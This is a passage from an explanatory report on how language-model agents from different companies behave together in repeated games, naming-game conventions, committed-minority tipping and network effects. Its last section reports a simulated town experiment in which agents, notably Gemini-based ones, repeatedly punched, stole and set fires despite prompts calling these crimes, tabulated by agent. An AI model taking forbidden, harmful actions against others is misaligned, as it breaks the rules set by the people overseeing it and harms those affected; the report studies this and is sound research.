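3. The 8B model continues to defect, and both now get 1 point per round. Since the 8B model almost never cooperates, the growing record gives the 70B model no reason to try again.

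The timing in step 2 follows from the distances published by Lekeas and Stamatopoulos, which measure how far a pair's play is from the equilibrium. If the two players cooperate in shares *a* and *b* of the rounds, the distance in this game is √(2*a*² + 2*b*²), which is 0 for constant mutual defection and 2 for constant cooperation. The pairings with the 8B model averaged between 0.07 and 0.09. Even if the larger model did all the cooperating, it cooperated in only about three of the 50 rounds.

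If the larger model cooperated twice before defecting, it finished with 48 points and the 8B model with 58. Two of the larger models playing together got 150 each. The 8B model therefore scored slightly more than its partner but far less than it could have earned by cooperating. Reciprocity protected the larger model from lasting exploitation but could not restore cooperation, because that requires a partner that responds to reciprocity.

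Lekeas and Stamatopoulos call this spread contagious and describe it as an effect in mixed populations. However, they tested only pairs, and every game started with an empty record. Their experiment shows that a defector changes how its partner behaves towards it, but not that the partner goes on to defect against a third agent. In the warehouse group, for example, C might refuse to lend to E but keep lending to A.

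### A convention that favours one seat

The same twelve pairings played Battle of the Sexes, a coordination game in which the players want to match but prefer different outcomes. If both choose Opera, seat A gets 2 points and seat B gets 1. If both choose Football, the payoffs are reversed. If they choose differently, neither gets anything. When the models answered directly, eleven of the twelve pairings settled mostly or entirely on Opera, regardless of which model sat in which seat.

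The models in seat B had information that Football would give them more points. Over 50 rounds of Opera, they got 50 points and their partners got 100. The agreement on Opera could come from deference to Player A, but Opera was also the first option in the prompt, and this game alone cannot separate the two explanations. The models in the focal-point experiments also often chose the first option. If option order is the cause, models from different companies can share a convention before they interact, and whoever orders the options decides which player benefits.

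One self-play result shows how a different partner can help. When the software always used each model's most likely answer, two copies of Qwen2.5-32B alternated between Opera and Football out of step and mismatched in all 50 rounds, as happens when each player copies the other's last choice. Llama 3.1 also tends to copy its partner after a failure in the naming game, which works only if the partner keeps its choice. In runs with the usual randomness, Qwen2.5-32B still coordinated less well with its own copy than with Llama-3-70B. A mixed pair cannot coordinate more often than the average of the two self-play rates in a first meeting, but it can over repeated meetings.

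### Differences in cooperation between providers

Four models are too few to show how common unresponsive defectors are. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) compared 25 models from seven developers in 38 games and 51,906 trials. The prompts describe the payoffs in words and give the options neutral letters, such as J and F, in random order. They also state the number of rounds, usually ten. Sixteen mostly cheaper models played each other and copies of themselves, five times per pairing in each game. The other nine, all frontier models, played only against scripted opponents, such as one that always defects and one that copies its partner's last move.

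The models coordinated about equally well, with scores between 0.62 and 0.85. Their cooperation rates, averaged over ten games in which cooperating lowers a player's own payoff, ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6.

| Developer | Models | Average cooperation | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 6 | 55.2% | 39.3–71.5% |
| Alibaba | 1 | 49.4% | – |
| Mistral | 1 | 37.5% | – |
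| DeepSeek | 2 | 33.8% | 31.0–36.6% |
| Google | 6 | 32.2% | 8.3–56.8% |
| OpenAI | 8 | 28.3% | 1.5–53.7% |
| Meta | 1 | 19.9% | – |

Affonso concludes that a model's provider predicts cooperation better than its size, reasoning ability or generation. But the provider is of limited use for predicting a particular encounter, because cooperation rates span about 50 percentage points among OpenAI's models and about the same among Google's. This is partly because cooperation changed greatly from one version to the next.

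The comparison between providers is also uneven because the models did not all face the same opponents. The four most cooperative models are Anthropic's frontier models, and they played only against scripts. Among the sixteen models that played each other, Google's Gemini 3 Flash cooperated most, at 56.8%, while Anthropic's two entries cooperated about 40% of the time. Some of Anthropic's lead in the table could therefore come from playing against scripts.

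### How a model responds to its partner's last move

A model's average cooperation rate doesn't show how it treats different partners. Affonso also calculated how often each model cooperated after its partner cooperated and after its partner defected, and used these two rates to sort the models into types.

| Model | After cooperation | After defection | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 92.8% | 4.5% | Strict reciprocator |
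| Gemini 3 Flash | 83.6% | 0.3% | Grudge-holder |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 68.5% | 5.1% | Strict reciprocator |
| GPT-4o Mini | 67.2% | 18.3% | Moderate reciprocator |
| GPT-4.1 Nano | 35.0% | 5.9% | Weak reciprocator |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 14.3% | 22.2% | Anti-reciprocator |
| GPT-5 Nano | 2.1% | 1.0% | Unconditional defector |

These figures make it possible to estimate what happens when two types meet. Let *a* be the chance that a model cooperates after its partner cooperated, *b* the chance after its partner defected, and *y* the chance that the partner cooperated in the last round. The model then cooperates in the next round with probability

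*b* + (*a* − *b*)*y*.

If Claude Haiku 4.5 and a copy of itself both cooperate in the first round, Haiku's chance of cooperating in the second is 68.5%. If Haiku cooperates first with GPT-5 Nano, which cooperates in only 2.4% of first rounds, that chance is 6.6%. Haiku's cooperation raises GPT-5 Nano's chance of cooperating from 1.0% to 2.1%. These estimates are rough because Affonso's percentages combine ten different games and many opponents, but they show that GPT-5 Nano influences Haiku much more than Haiku influences GPT-5 Nano. The difference *a* − *b* is 63.4 points for Haiku and 1.1 points for GPT-5 Nano.

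Models' unequal responsiveness to their partners helps explain the main result of Affonso's cross-play. Most of the sixteen models cooperated no more with other models, on average, than with their own copies, so self-play gives a rough upper limit. The least cooperative models are also among the least responsive, so they lower their partners' cooperation while barely changing their own. If every model responded equally strongly, cooperation in mixed pairs would fall between the two models' self-play levels, and uncooperative models would cooperate more with others than with their own copies. The limit applies to averages, so a model may still cooperate more with one particular partner than with its own copy.

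The two percentages are not enough to show that Gemini 3 Flash is a "grudge-holder". Affonso interprets its near-zero cooperation after a defection as permanent punishment for a single defection, but an agent that copies its partner's last move also never cooperates right after a defection. Distinguishing the two requires testing what the model does when a partner defects once and then returns to cooperating. The difference matters for a group's norm because an agent that copies would accept the partner back, while one that holds a grudge would turn one mistake into a permanent breakdown.

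Models also differ in how they treat the last round. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated in 54.1% of ninth rounds and in none of the tenth rounds. Claude Opus 4.6's cooperation rate barely changed, from 55.6% to 56.9%. Two such models could have quite different reasons for cooperating through the first nine rounds, and an experiment with no announced end would not reveal the difference.

### When an agent knows how similar its partner is

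None of the prompts in these cross-play experiments identified the partner's model, so the differences came from what the partner did. An agent that learns which model its partner runs on may behave differently before the partner has done anything.

*Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) gave nine models a score, from 0% to 100%, for how similar their partner was to them. In a prisoner's dilemma, six of the nine always defected at 0% and always cooperated at 100%. Each of the six switched to full cooperation at a score between 60% and 80%.

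A simple calculation supports switching at some such point. In the lending game between warehouse agents, let *s* be the probability that the partner makes the same choice as the agent. Lending then earns 2*s* − (1 − *s*) = 3*s* − 1 points on average, and refusing earns 3(1 − *s*) = 3 − 3*s*. Lending therefore earns more on average when *s* is above two thirds. The threshold would be different with other payoffs.

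The argument treats an agent's own choice as evidence about its partner's. Many decision theorists reject it, because the choice does not cause the partner to do anything, and refusing to cooperate earns 1 point more whatever the partner does. The models in Sinishaw and colleagues' experiment knew that their partner was a copy, but most of the open-weight ones scored only between 0.2 and 0.65 in the prisoner's dilemma, where 1 means full cooperation.

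If the results hold outside the laboratory, telling agents that a partner runs on another company's model could reduce cooperation even between models that would otherwise have cooperated. Different names don't reliably indicate different behavior, since Llama-3-70B and the two larger Qwen models all cooperated in every round when they answered directly. In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, signals about a partner's model were much less effective when more than two players had to cooperate, so they are unlikely to sustain cooperation in a larger group by themselves.

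### How much depends on the prompt

All of these experiments compare models under particular prompts, and small changes to a prompt can matter more than a change of model. In *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*, Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026) described the same strategic, payoff-maximising player to a model as plain prose, a bulleted list and a table. In a ten-round prisoner's dilemma with 30 runs per format, changing the format alone shifted GPT-5.2's cooperation rate by as much as 76 percentage points, while it shifted another model's rate by 1 point.

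By comparison, the most and least cooperative of Affonso's 25 models are 70 points apart, so one model in two formats can differ more than any two models in his study. Affonso varied the letters and their order to guard against some of these effects, but did not run his planned tests of different cover stories, goals and personalities at scale. His rates reliably describe how the models behaved under his prompts, but are a much less certain guide to how agents on those models will behave under a commercial product's prompts.

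Lekeas and Stamatopoulos found that their results also depended on wording. They removed the name "Prisoner's Dilemma", rescaled the payoffs without changing the structure of the game, and replaced the words Cooperate and Defect with Circle and Square. In self-play, the cooperation rates of the three larger models fell from 100% to between 36% and 52%, while Llama-3-8B's rose from 2% to 72%, making it the most cooperative of the four.

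The larger models cooperated constantly because of the labels, and no other change reduced their cooperation much. The 8B model's defection depended on how the game was framed. Measurements inside the 8B model fit the finding about labels. When the prompt contained the words Cooperate and Defect, the probability of cooperating rose sharply to about 95% in the late layers, then fell back in the last one. With Circle and Square, this late rise disappeared. Since the mixed pairs played only the version labelled Cooperate and Defect, it is unknown whether the 8B model would still lead its partners to defect under neutral wording.

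When Llama-3-70B reasoned step by step before answering, it defected in almost every round against its own copy. Commercial agents often reason before they act, so they may not show the unbroken cooperation seen between large models that answer in one word.

Coordination also depends on what information the agents are given. Describing the partner's city raised the Qwen models' score on the Amsterdam questions from 1.92 to 2.80. In Hanabi, Grok 3 Mini was 3.6 points ahead of o4-mini when the agents had to keep track of the cards themselves, but only about 2 points ahead when the software did it for them.

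The evidence that models tend to stop cooperating with a partner that defects is stronger than the evidence for any model's cooperation rate. Models from several companies did this in both Lekeas and Stamatopoulos's named game and Affonso's games with neutral letters. Llama 3.3 70B is a clear exception, and the models that defect whatever their partner does have little cooperation to withdraw.

Deployed agents can also differ in their harness. Two companies may build agents on the same model but give them different instructions, and GPT-5.2's 76-point shift suggests that such agents could treat each other much as agents on different models would. A cross-play experiment that gives both partners the same prompt measures the effect of the model. To predict how two commercial agents will interact, a researcher would need to let each keep its own prompt and repeat the pairing with several equivalent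 wordings to see whether the result holds.

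## Whose convention a mixed population adopts

Suppose two companies that run warehouse agents on different models begin shipping goods to each other. One company's agents have always stamped M, and the other's have always stamped Q. Neither letter is better, but shipments between the companies will fail until one side switches. In the most direct experiment on this question, the side with the more capable model usually kept its convention.

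### Three models with three meaningless labels

In *Who Is the Influencer?*, Minegishi, Feng and colleagues (2026) put three models from one family into groups of 24 agents, with eight agents on each model. The agents play a naming game in which the program picks a speaker and a listener at random at each step. The speaker sees the last 20 labels it has heard and a shuffled list of three candidates, all meaningless strings such as "fmhja", and chooses one of the candidates. The listener adds that label to its memory and drops the oldest one, while the speaker's memory does not change. The prompt describes both players as choosing a label for the same thing, but it includes no goal of agreeing and no reward.

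Groups still agree in this game. Tanaka (2026), in *When Is Collective Intelligence a Lottery?*, studied groups on a single model and attributed their agreement to agents hearing each other's words but not knowing each other's leanings. An agent that is evenly split between two labels still has to say one, and the listener then becomes a little more likely to repeat it. These chance choices build up until everyone uses the same label. When Tanaka gave GPT-4o agents the labels Dog and Cat, the winner varied from run to run in groups of eight, while Cat won consistently in groups of 800, much as the group-size thresholds of Flint and colleagues would suggest.

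Minegishi and colleagues started their groups in complete disagreement by filling every agent's memory, before each game, with the label assigned to its model. In the Claude groups, for example, the Opus 5 agents had only one label in memory, the Sonnet 5 agents another and the Haiku 4.5 agents a third. They ran 108 trials in each of seven families: Claude 5, Gemini, Gemma 4, two generations of GPT (4.1 and 5) and two of Qwen (2.5 and 3.5). They also varied which model received which label, so that a bias towards one label would not favour one model.

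In every family, the strongest model's label won most often, followed by the middle model's and then the weakest model's. "Strongest" means the highest score on standard benchmarks, and in the three open-weight families (Gemma 4 and the two Qwen families) the strongest model was also the largest. In the Gemma groups, the largest model's label won 78% of trials, where chance would give 33%. The smallest model's label won between 7% and 9% of trials in each open-weight family.

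The Gemini groups most closely resemble a real model update because they mix three successive versions of one product, Gemini 2.5, 3.5 and 3.8 Flash. These groups adopted the newest version's label most often. However, each version started with its own label, whereas an updated agent would normally inherit its predecessor's.

In the runs that Minegishi and colleagues plotted, every agent's memory filled with a mixture of labels before the whole group settled on one. This included the agents on the strongest model, so the winning agents did not simply refuse to change.

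A simpler version of the experiment had two labels, twelve agents on each of two models, and a memory of six labels. Minegishi and colleagues ran 48 trials for each pair of models.

| Larger model | Smaller model | Trials won by the larger model's label |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | GPT-5 mini | 32 of 48 (0.67) |
| Claude Opus 5 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 39 of 48 (0.81) |
| Gemma 4 31B | Gemma 4 E4B | 32 of 48 (0.67) |
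| Qwen 3.5 122B | Qwen 3.5 35B | 40 of 48 (0.83) |

These are clear advantages over the 0.50 expected by chance, but the weaker side kept its label in up to a third of trials. A longer memory usually helped the larger model. Qwen 2.5 32B beat Qwen 2.5 14B in 56% of trials when agents remembered six labels and in 92% when they remembered forty. But GPT-5's advantage over GPT-5 mini did not grow when memory increased from six labels to twenty.

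### What predicts influence outside a family

Minegishi and colleagues also mixed three models of similar size from different families: Gemma 4 31B, Qwen 2.5 32B and Qwen 3.5 27B. The three labels won 0.39, 0.36 and 0.25 of trials, a split even enough that they named no dominant model. They concluded that influence becomes pronounced only when models differ greatly in size or capability.

Size and capability normally rise together within a model family, but Gemma 4 31B and Qwen 2.5 32B are close in size and differ in capability. Gemma scores 85.2% on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, and the older Qwen model scores 69.0%. Their near-even result fits size better than benchmark scores, because Gemma should have won easily if scores determined influence. But one mixture is very little evidence for a general rule about companies' models.

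Conversations between two models give another reason to doubt a single ranking. Ko and Geiping (2026), in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, had pairs of models debate controversial topics for 20 turns and measured how far each drifted from the style it settles into with its own copy. Claude Haiku 4.5 changed relatively little and drew its partners towards its own habits, such as commenting on the debate itself, while GPT-4.1 nano was especially easy to influence. Yet Haiku 4.5's label lost 39 of 48 trials to Opus 5, so its influence evidently depends on the partner or the task.

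Mixing models can also slow agreement. In *Opinion dynamics and mutual influence with LLM agents through dialog simulation* (2026), single-model groups converged faster and more predictably than mixed ones, and influence within the mixed groups was very uneven.

### Assertion strength

Minegishi and colleagues explain their result by how strongly each model follows the majority in its own memory. If an agent remembers 12 M labels and 8 Q labels, and says each label in proportion to its memory, it will say M 60% of the time. Most language models say the majority label more often than that, and assertion strength, *w*, is a fitted measure of how much more.

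If *m*ₖ is the share of label *k* in an agent's memory, the agent says label *k* with probability

*m*ₖ[1 + *w*(*m*ₖ − Σₗ *m*ₗ²)].

The sum is the average share of a label picked at random from memory. A label whose share is above the sum gains, and one whose share is below it loses. With 12 Ms and 8 Qs, the sum is 0.36 + 0.16 = 0.52. An agent with *w* = 0 says M 60% of the time, compared with 72% for *w* = 2.52 and 77% for *w* = 3.44.

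To estimate *w*, Minegishi and colleagues reconstructed each speaker's memory at every step of the 108 trials and compared it with what the speaker said. They accounted separately for agents that just repeat the last label they heard.

| Family | Large | Medium | Small |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 | 3.44 (31B) | 3.19 (26B) | 2.52 (E4B) |
| Qwen 3.5 | 2.91 (122B) | 1.55 (35B) | 0.22 (9B) |
| Qwen 2.5 | 3.01 (32B) | 1.92 (14B) | 0.80 (7B) |

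Within each family, assertion strength rises with size and ranks the models in the same order as their wins. This relationship with size does not hold across families. The smallest Gemma model has a higher value than Qwen 3.5 35B, and Qwen 2.5 32B has a slightly higher value than a Qwen 3.5 model almost four times its size. Comparing these values is risky because they come from different groups, but they give little support to the idea that the largest model in a population of agents from different companies will set the convention.

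Minegishi and colleagues conjecture that assertion strength reflects in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a pattern from the text in its prompt, which generally improves with size. They did not test this directly. The same fit did not separate the large and medium models in the GPT, Claude and Gemini families, so assertion strength does not yet explain why the strongest model won in those families.

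The formula is a rough description even for the open-weight models. For an agent with *w* = 3.44 and a memory split 80 to 20, it gives the rarer label a probability below zero. It can therefore describe agents with fairly mixed memories, but not agents whose memories contain almost only one label.

### The energy and the replicator equation

To get from single agents to a whole group, Minegishi and colleagues borrowed a picture from physics, in which a ball rolls downhill into one of several valleys. Each valley stands for agreement on one label. Let *x*ₖ be the share of label *k* in what the whole group currently says, and let *w*ₖ be the assertion strength of the model whose agents started with that label. The height of the landscape, which they call its energy, is

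*E* = −½ Σₖ *w*ₖ*x*ₖ².

The squares measure how concentrated the group is. They add up to one third when three labels are equally common and to one when everyone says the same label. The weights *w*ₖ make agreement on a strong model's label count for more, and the minus sign means that more agreement gives lower energy. Full agreement on label *k* has an energy of −*w*ₖ/2, so in the Gemma groups the valley is 1.72 deep for the 31B model's label and 1.26 deep for the E4B model's label. In a single-model group all the valleys are equally deep, which is why the winning label in Tanaka's small groups is random.

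The group moves downhill according to the replicator equation, which biologists use to describe how the more successful variants in a population spread:

d*x*ₖ/dτ = *x*ₖ(*w*ₖ*x*ₖ − Σₗ *w*ₗ*x*ₗ²).

- The left side is the speed at which label *k*'s share changes. Time τ counts memory lifetimes, so one unit is roughly how long it takes to replace all 20 labels in every agent's memory.
- The *x*ₖ in front means that a label nobody says cannot spread, because agents only repeat what they have heard.
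- The product *w*ₖ*x*ₖ is the pull of label *k*. It is large if the label is already common and if a strong model brought it.
- The sum is the average pull of all the labels, weighted by how common each one is. A label grows if its pull is above this average and shrinks if it is below.

In a Gemma group, each label starts with a share of one third. At that point the pull is 1.15 for the 31B model's label, 1.06 for the 26B model's and 0.84 for the E4B model's, and the average is 1.02. The 31B model's label therefore grows at about 13% per memory lifetime and the 26B model's at about 5%, while the E4B model's shrinks at about 18%. As the leading label becomes more common, its pull rises, and eventually the pull of the 26B model's label also falls below the average.

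The equation predicts each round's movement moderately well, with correlations of 0.55 to 0.65 in the three open-weight families. But Minegishi and colleagues estimated the strengths from the same runs they used to test the equation, so the correlations show that the account is consistent with the data but don't establish that it can predict a new group.

Their analysis also exposes a flaw in the equation, which gives each label the strength of the model that introduced it, even when other models are now using it. Once the E4B model's label has spread, the 31B agents repeat it with their own full strength, but the equation still assigns it only 2.52. In trials that the smallest model's label won, the group often moved uphill on the equation's landscape. A version that counts each agent's strength toward the label it is currently using describes those trials better, but it makes every valley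 equally deep and so cannot be used to predict which model's label is likely to win. The strong model's advantage probably arises early, while its agents still hold their own label.

### How large a share a label needs to spread

With only two labels, the equation gives a tipping share, the share above which a label tends to spread and below which it tends to disappear. If the first label has share *x*, the second has 1 − *x*, and the equation simplifies to

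d*x*/dτ = *x*(1 − *x*)[*w*₁*x* − *w*₂(1 − *x*)].

The factors outside the square brackets are positive as long as both labels are in use, so the brackets decide the direction. They are zero when *w*₁*x* = *w*₂(1 − *x*), which gives

*x*\* = *w*₂/(*w*₁ + *w*₂).

With the fitted Gemma strengths of 3.44 and 2.52, the stronger model's label spreads once that model makes up more than 2.52/5.96, or about 42%, of the population. The weaker model has to exceed 3.44/5.96, or about 58%, for its label to spread. In a group of 24 agents whose memories are full of their own labels, the stronger model therefore needs 11 agents and the weaker model needs 14.

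Suppose three warehouse agents on the weaker model stamp M and two on the stronger model stamp Q. Q starts with 40% of the group, just short of its tipping share, so the equation predicts that the group will adopt M. If another agent on the stronger model joined with its own memory of Qs, Q would have half the group, and the group should adopt Q instead.

These figures are an illustration. Minegishi and colleagues fitted the strengths in groups of three models. The equation also leaves out chance, so it predicts that the larger Gemma model's label always wins from an even split. In the real two-model groups, that label won about two thirds of trials with a memory of six and 90% with a memory of 20. In a group of five, a few lucky meetings could easily outweigh the difference between 40% and 42%.

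### Overturning a settled convention

When both sides run on the same model, the tipping share is one half. Much smaller groups can still overturn a convention if their members never give way. Ashery and colleagues tested this by filling every ordinary agent's memory with successful matches on one letter, Q or M, then adding a committed minority of agents that always chose the other letter. The critical mass is the smallest committed minority that gets the whole group to switch.

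| Model | Group size | Needed to overturn M | Needed to overturn Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 48 | 6 (13%) | 1 (2%) |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 24 | 10 (42%) | 0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 24 | 5 (21%) | 5 (21%) |
| Llama 2 70B | 24 | 16 (67%) | 11 (46%) |

On each of these models, most groups that start with no history adopt the letter M. All 40 groups on Llama 3 and all 40 on Llama 3.1 chose it, compared with 26 of 40 on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The difference between the two thresholds was large on the Llama models, which leaned strongly towards M, and absent on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which leaned weakly.

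A threshold exists because isolated mismatches do little to weaken a convention. Suppose an ordinary agent in a group of 24 remembers its last five interactions. If two members are committed to the other letter, there is a 6% chance that at least two of those five interactions were with them. If six are committed, the chance is 39%. Tripling the minority makes that outcome about six times as likely, and every ordinary agent that switches then exposes others to the new letter.

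A group of Llama 3.1 agents switched from Q to M immediately, even though it had no dissenters and the agents' memories were full of successful matches on Q. The agents' first choices are split almost evenly, so checking them would not have revealed the problem.

Ashery and colleagues used models from 2023 and 2024, gave each group only one model, and ran each condition ten times, or three times for Llama 3. The size of the committed minority needed to change a group's convention also varied widely in a later study by Bin Tareaf, which used groups of small open-weight models and a game with ten names. A minority of 20% was enough with two models, five models required 30% or more, and with two others even 40%, the largest minority tested, was not enough. In similar experiments with people, the threshold was between 21% and 25%.

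His results also suggest that assertion strength fitted in one game is not enough to predict how firmly a model will hold a convention in another. A model that follows the majority in its memory more strongly should need a larger minority to change its convention. Qwen 2.5 14B has more than twice the fitted assertion strength of Qwen 2.5 7B, but its groups abandoned the established name when the minority reached 20%, while the 7B model's groups kept it until the minority reached 40%. The two games differ in several ways, including payoffs and the number of names, and a shared preference for the established name could have protected it.

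### What this suggests about a model swap

None of these experiments changed a model partway through, so applying their results to a model swap requires an inference. That inference is fairly direct for Ashery and colleagues' game, because an agent's memory there contains only letters, matches and points, so a record of five matches on Q looks the same whichever model produced it.

Suppose 24 agents on Claude 3.5 Sonnet have settled on Q, and an engineer moves all of them to Llama 3.1 with their memories intact. Ashery and colleagues' Llama 3.1 groups abandoned Q from this same state, so this group should also switch to M, even though no agent has argued for M and all their remembered interactions support Q.

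A swap in the other direction could weaken a convention without anyone noticing. If 24 agents on Llama 3.1 have settled on M and are switched to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, they should keep stamping M, and an operator who checked the next hundred shipments would see nothing wrong. But five committed agents could now overturn the convention, where it previously took ten. To detect this, the operator would have to test the convention with dissenters as well as watch it in ordinary use.

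Minegishi and colleagues' results indicate that more capable models follow their memories more closely, so moving to one should make a convention safer, but only if the new model has no bias towards a competing convention. With meaningless labels, a strong model amplifies whatever it remembers. With the letters Q and M, Llama 3.1's bias towards M overrode a memory containing only Q. Predicting the effect of a swap therefore requires measuring both how closely the new model follows an inherited majority and whether it is biased towards or against the particular convention.

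The effect of replacing only some of the agents is harder to predict. If six of the 24 Claude agents were switched to Llama 3.1, they would lean towards M, but at least three quarters of their meetings would still be with agents using Q. Those meetings could bring them back to Q, so they would not be a committed minority. The figures in the table are not enough to determine whether six such agents would switch the group to M.

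### When agents meet only some of the others

In all the experiments so far, any agent could meet any other. Real agents mostly deal with a limited set of partners, though a few agents, such as a central dispatcher, deal with very many. *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations* simulated 10,000 agents on networks, using the choice probabilities that Flint and colleagues had extracted from four models. On the network with the most uneven connections, the median critical mass was 3% when the committed agents were the best connected, 16% when they were placed at random, and 35% when they were the least connected.

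The three figures are nearly equal when measured as shares of connections instead of shares of agents. The best-connected 2.5% of agents have about 55 connections each, compared with an average of 8.6, so they account for about 16% of all connections. The least connected 35% have about four each, which also comes to about 16%. The committed agents' influence seems to depend on how much of the group's conversation they take part in. If the same is true of model updates, replacing the model behind one busy dispatcher could affect a convention more than replacing the models behind a dozen quiet warehouses. The simulations did not test this, because every population ran on a single model.

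Limiting each agent to four fixed partners also changed how many randomly placed dissenters it took to overturn a convention. The table shows medians over the word pairs. The "favoured" word is the one groups normally adopt when any agent can meet any other.

| Model | Favoured word: all can meet | Favoured word: four partners | Other word: all can meet | Other word: four partners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
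| GPT-4o | 16.6% | 12.2% | 10.2% | 5.1% |
| Phi-4 | 28.8% | 12.8% | 26.2% | 10.2% |
| QwQ-32B | 43.5% | 42.2% | 23.0% | 7.0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 23.7% | 30.7% | 0.2% | 0.3% |

In most cases a convention was easier to overturn when agents had few partners, probably because committed agents cluster by chance. If 12% of agents are committed and everyone can meet everyone, each ordinary agent hears the alternative in about 12% of its meetings. If each agent has only four partners, about 7% of agents will have at least two committed partners and hear the alternative half the time or more. Those agents can switch first and then influence their neighbours. Llama 3.1 was an exception, since its favoured words were harder to overturn when agents had few partners.

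The network of connections between agents can even change which convention forms. When GPT-4o agents chose between "she" and "he" and could all meet, "she" won 95% of runs in groups of 1,000 and every run in larger groups. When each agent had four fixed partners, "he" won 71% of runs in groups of 1,000 and every run in groups of 100,000. Such reversals were rare, though: the same word won most runs under all conditions in 40 of the 42 combinations of model and word pair that always reached agreement.

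A group may also keep several conventions. In *Exploring the Topology and Memory of Consensus*, 16 agents on Gemini 2.0 Flash played on eight different networks, and the more centralised networks consistently preserved more competing conventions. Giving agents a longer memory made those networks settle sooner, but into a lasting division. Agents that linked separate parts of a network matched their partners less often than agents in close-knit neighbourhoods. If the two shipping companies mostly deal with their own warehouses, each might keep its letter indefinitely, and failures might fall mainly on the few agents that trade across the boundary. Minegishi and colleagues tested only groups in which everyone could meet, so it is unknown whether a strong model's label would spread across such a boundary.

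### Why an ordinary newcomer is not a committed agent

A critical mass of 21% refers to committed agents, each of which causes a mismatch at every meeting until the group adopts its convention. It is not the share of ordinary new agents a group can safely admit, because ordinary agents change their behaviour in response to what they hear. When a Llama 3.1 agent with an empty memory joins a group settled on M, it almost always copies its partner after a first mismatch, so it will cause about half a mismatch on average before it conforms.

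Models differ in how readily they accept an unfamiliar word. De Nobili and colleagues let a language model decide how a listener in the older naming game responds to a word not on its list. Early in the game, Llama 3.1 8B accepted such words up to half the time when its choices were most random, whereas Phi-3 14B almost never did. Accepting a word meant that the listener deleted all its other words, but the prompt only asked "Do we add w to the list?", with the word in place of *w*. These rates may therefore reflect how each model understood the question more than its willingness to conform.

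Whether an agent is committed can depend more on its harness than on its model. If a company writes "always stamp Q" into its agents' system prompts, and the agents obey, they will act as a committed minority on any model. They would also keep stamping Q after a model update, whereas agents that had only learned Q from their partners might drop it.

The agents on the strongest models in Minegishi and colleagues' groups influenced the others because their memories were already full of their own label and they followed those memories closely. They were not committed in this sense, and a newcomer that followed its memory just as closely but started with an empty one would conform quickly. After hearing M twelve times and Q eight times, an agent with the assertion strength of Gemma 4 31B says M 77% of the time, which reinforces the group's majority. The effect of adding a more capable model to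 a company's established group is therefore likely to differ greatly depending on whether the new agents arrive with records from somewhere else.

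## Rule-keeping and cooperation in mixed societies that run for days

In a two-player game, an agent can usually only cooperate or defect. Agents that share a world for two weeks can steal, vote, lie, set fires or keep a neighbour alive, and others can respond days later. In the longest experiment of this kind, agents running on different models broke the same rules at very different rates. There is much weaker evidence that they picked up habits from one another.

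### Five worlds under the same rules

*Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) describes five simulated towns that each ran for 15 days with ten agents. Four of the towns each used a single model (Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.1 Fast or GPT-5-mini), and the fifth mixed all four. Every town had the same map, tools, starting resources and ten roles, such as conflict mediator and resource strategist.

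Each agent's energy falls constantly, and an agent dies if its energy reaches zero. Recharging costs credits. Each agent starts with three credits and can get more by persuading the others to vote it a grant or by stealing. The prompt states that theft is illegal and physical violence is criminal, and the descriptions of the punching, stealing and arson tools also call these acts crimes. But the software does not block them, and the prompt lists punching and intimidation among the ways to restore "Influence", one of the needs an agent must maintain. Agents can propose laws at a town hall, and a proposal passes if 70% of agents support it. Proposals can change the constitution or remove an agent from the world.

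The experimenters wrote the prohibitions, so an agent that obeys them may only be following its prompt. Obedience becomes a norm in the behavioural sense if the agents' responses to one another maintain it. The mixed town offers a way to look for this, because its agents had the same rules as agents in the other towns but different neighbours.

The crime totals in the table come from *EMERGENCE WORLD*, Emergence AI's own account of the experiment. The other figures come mainly from the paper.

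| World | Alive at the end | Crimes | Voting | Articles added to the constitution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 10 | 0 | 332 votes on 58 proposals, 98% in favour | 32 |
| Gemini | 10 | 683 | Moderate, 55–85% in favour | 12 |
| Grok | 0 (all dead in about four days) | 183 | Few proposals | 0 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0 (all dead within seven days) | 2 | Proposals but no votes | 0 |
| Mixed | 3 | 352 | Heavy, about 55% in favour | 15 |

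A society can have little crime and still fail. The GPT-5-mini agents committed almost no crimes but did not do what was necessary to stay alive, while the Gemini agents committed crimes throughout and all survived.

The voting rule may partly explain the Claude world's 98% approval rate, which Akkil and colleagues describe as rubber-stamping. The proposer's support counts automatically, so in a town of ten a proposal passes as soon as six others vote for it. The Claude agents cast an average of 5.7 votes per proposal, so voting on many proposals probably ended before anyone who disagreed had voted.

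By Emergence AI's figures, the mixed town did worse than the results from its models' own worlds would predict. It had three Gemini agents, three Grok, two Claude and two GPT-5-mini. If each agent had done as well as the average agent in its own model's world, five would have survived and the town would have had about 260 crimes. Instead, three survived and the company counted 352 crimes, although a single run can't establish that mixing was the cause. Emergence AI suggests that mixing models may partly prevent the worst outcomes, because the mixed world's results fell between the extremes, but that comparison doesn't account for which models were in the mix.

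### The mixed world, agent by agent

Akkil and colleagues break down the mixed world's violations by agent. The last column shows violations as a share of everything the agent did.

| Agent | Model | Violence and threats | Thefts | Arson | Total | Share of actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flora | Gemini | 77 | 9 | 28 | 114 | 7.8% |
| Mira | Gemini | 66 | 11 | 25 | 102 | 3.1% |
| Blackbox | Grok | 8 | 1 | 0 | 9 | 1.4% |
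| Horizon | GPT-5-mini | 3 | 1 | 0 | 4 | 2.0% |
| Kade | Claude | 1 | 2 | 0 | 3 | 0.07% |
| Anchor | Gemini | 1 | 0 | 2 | 3 | 0.6% |
| Spark | GPT-5-mini | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.1% |
| Anvil | Grok | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.2% |
| Genome | Grok | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
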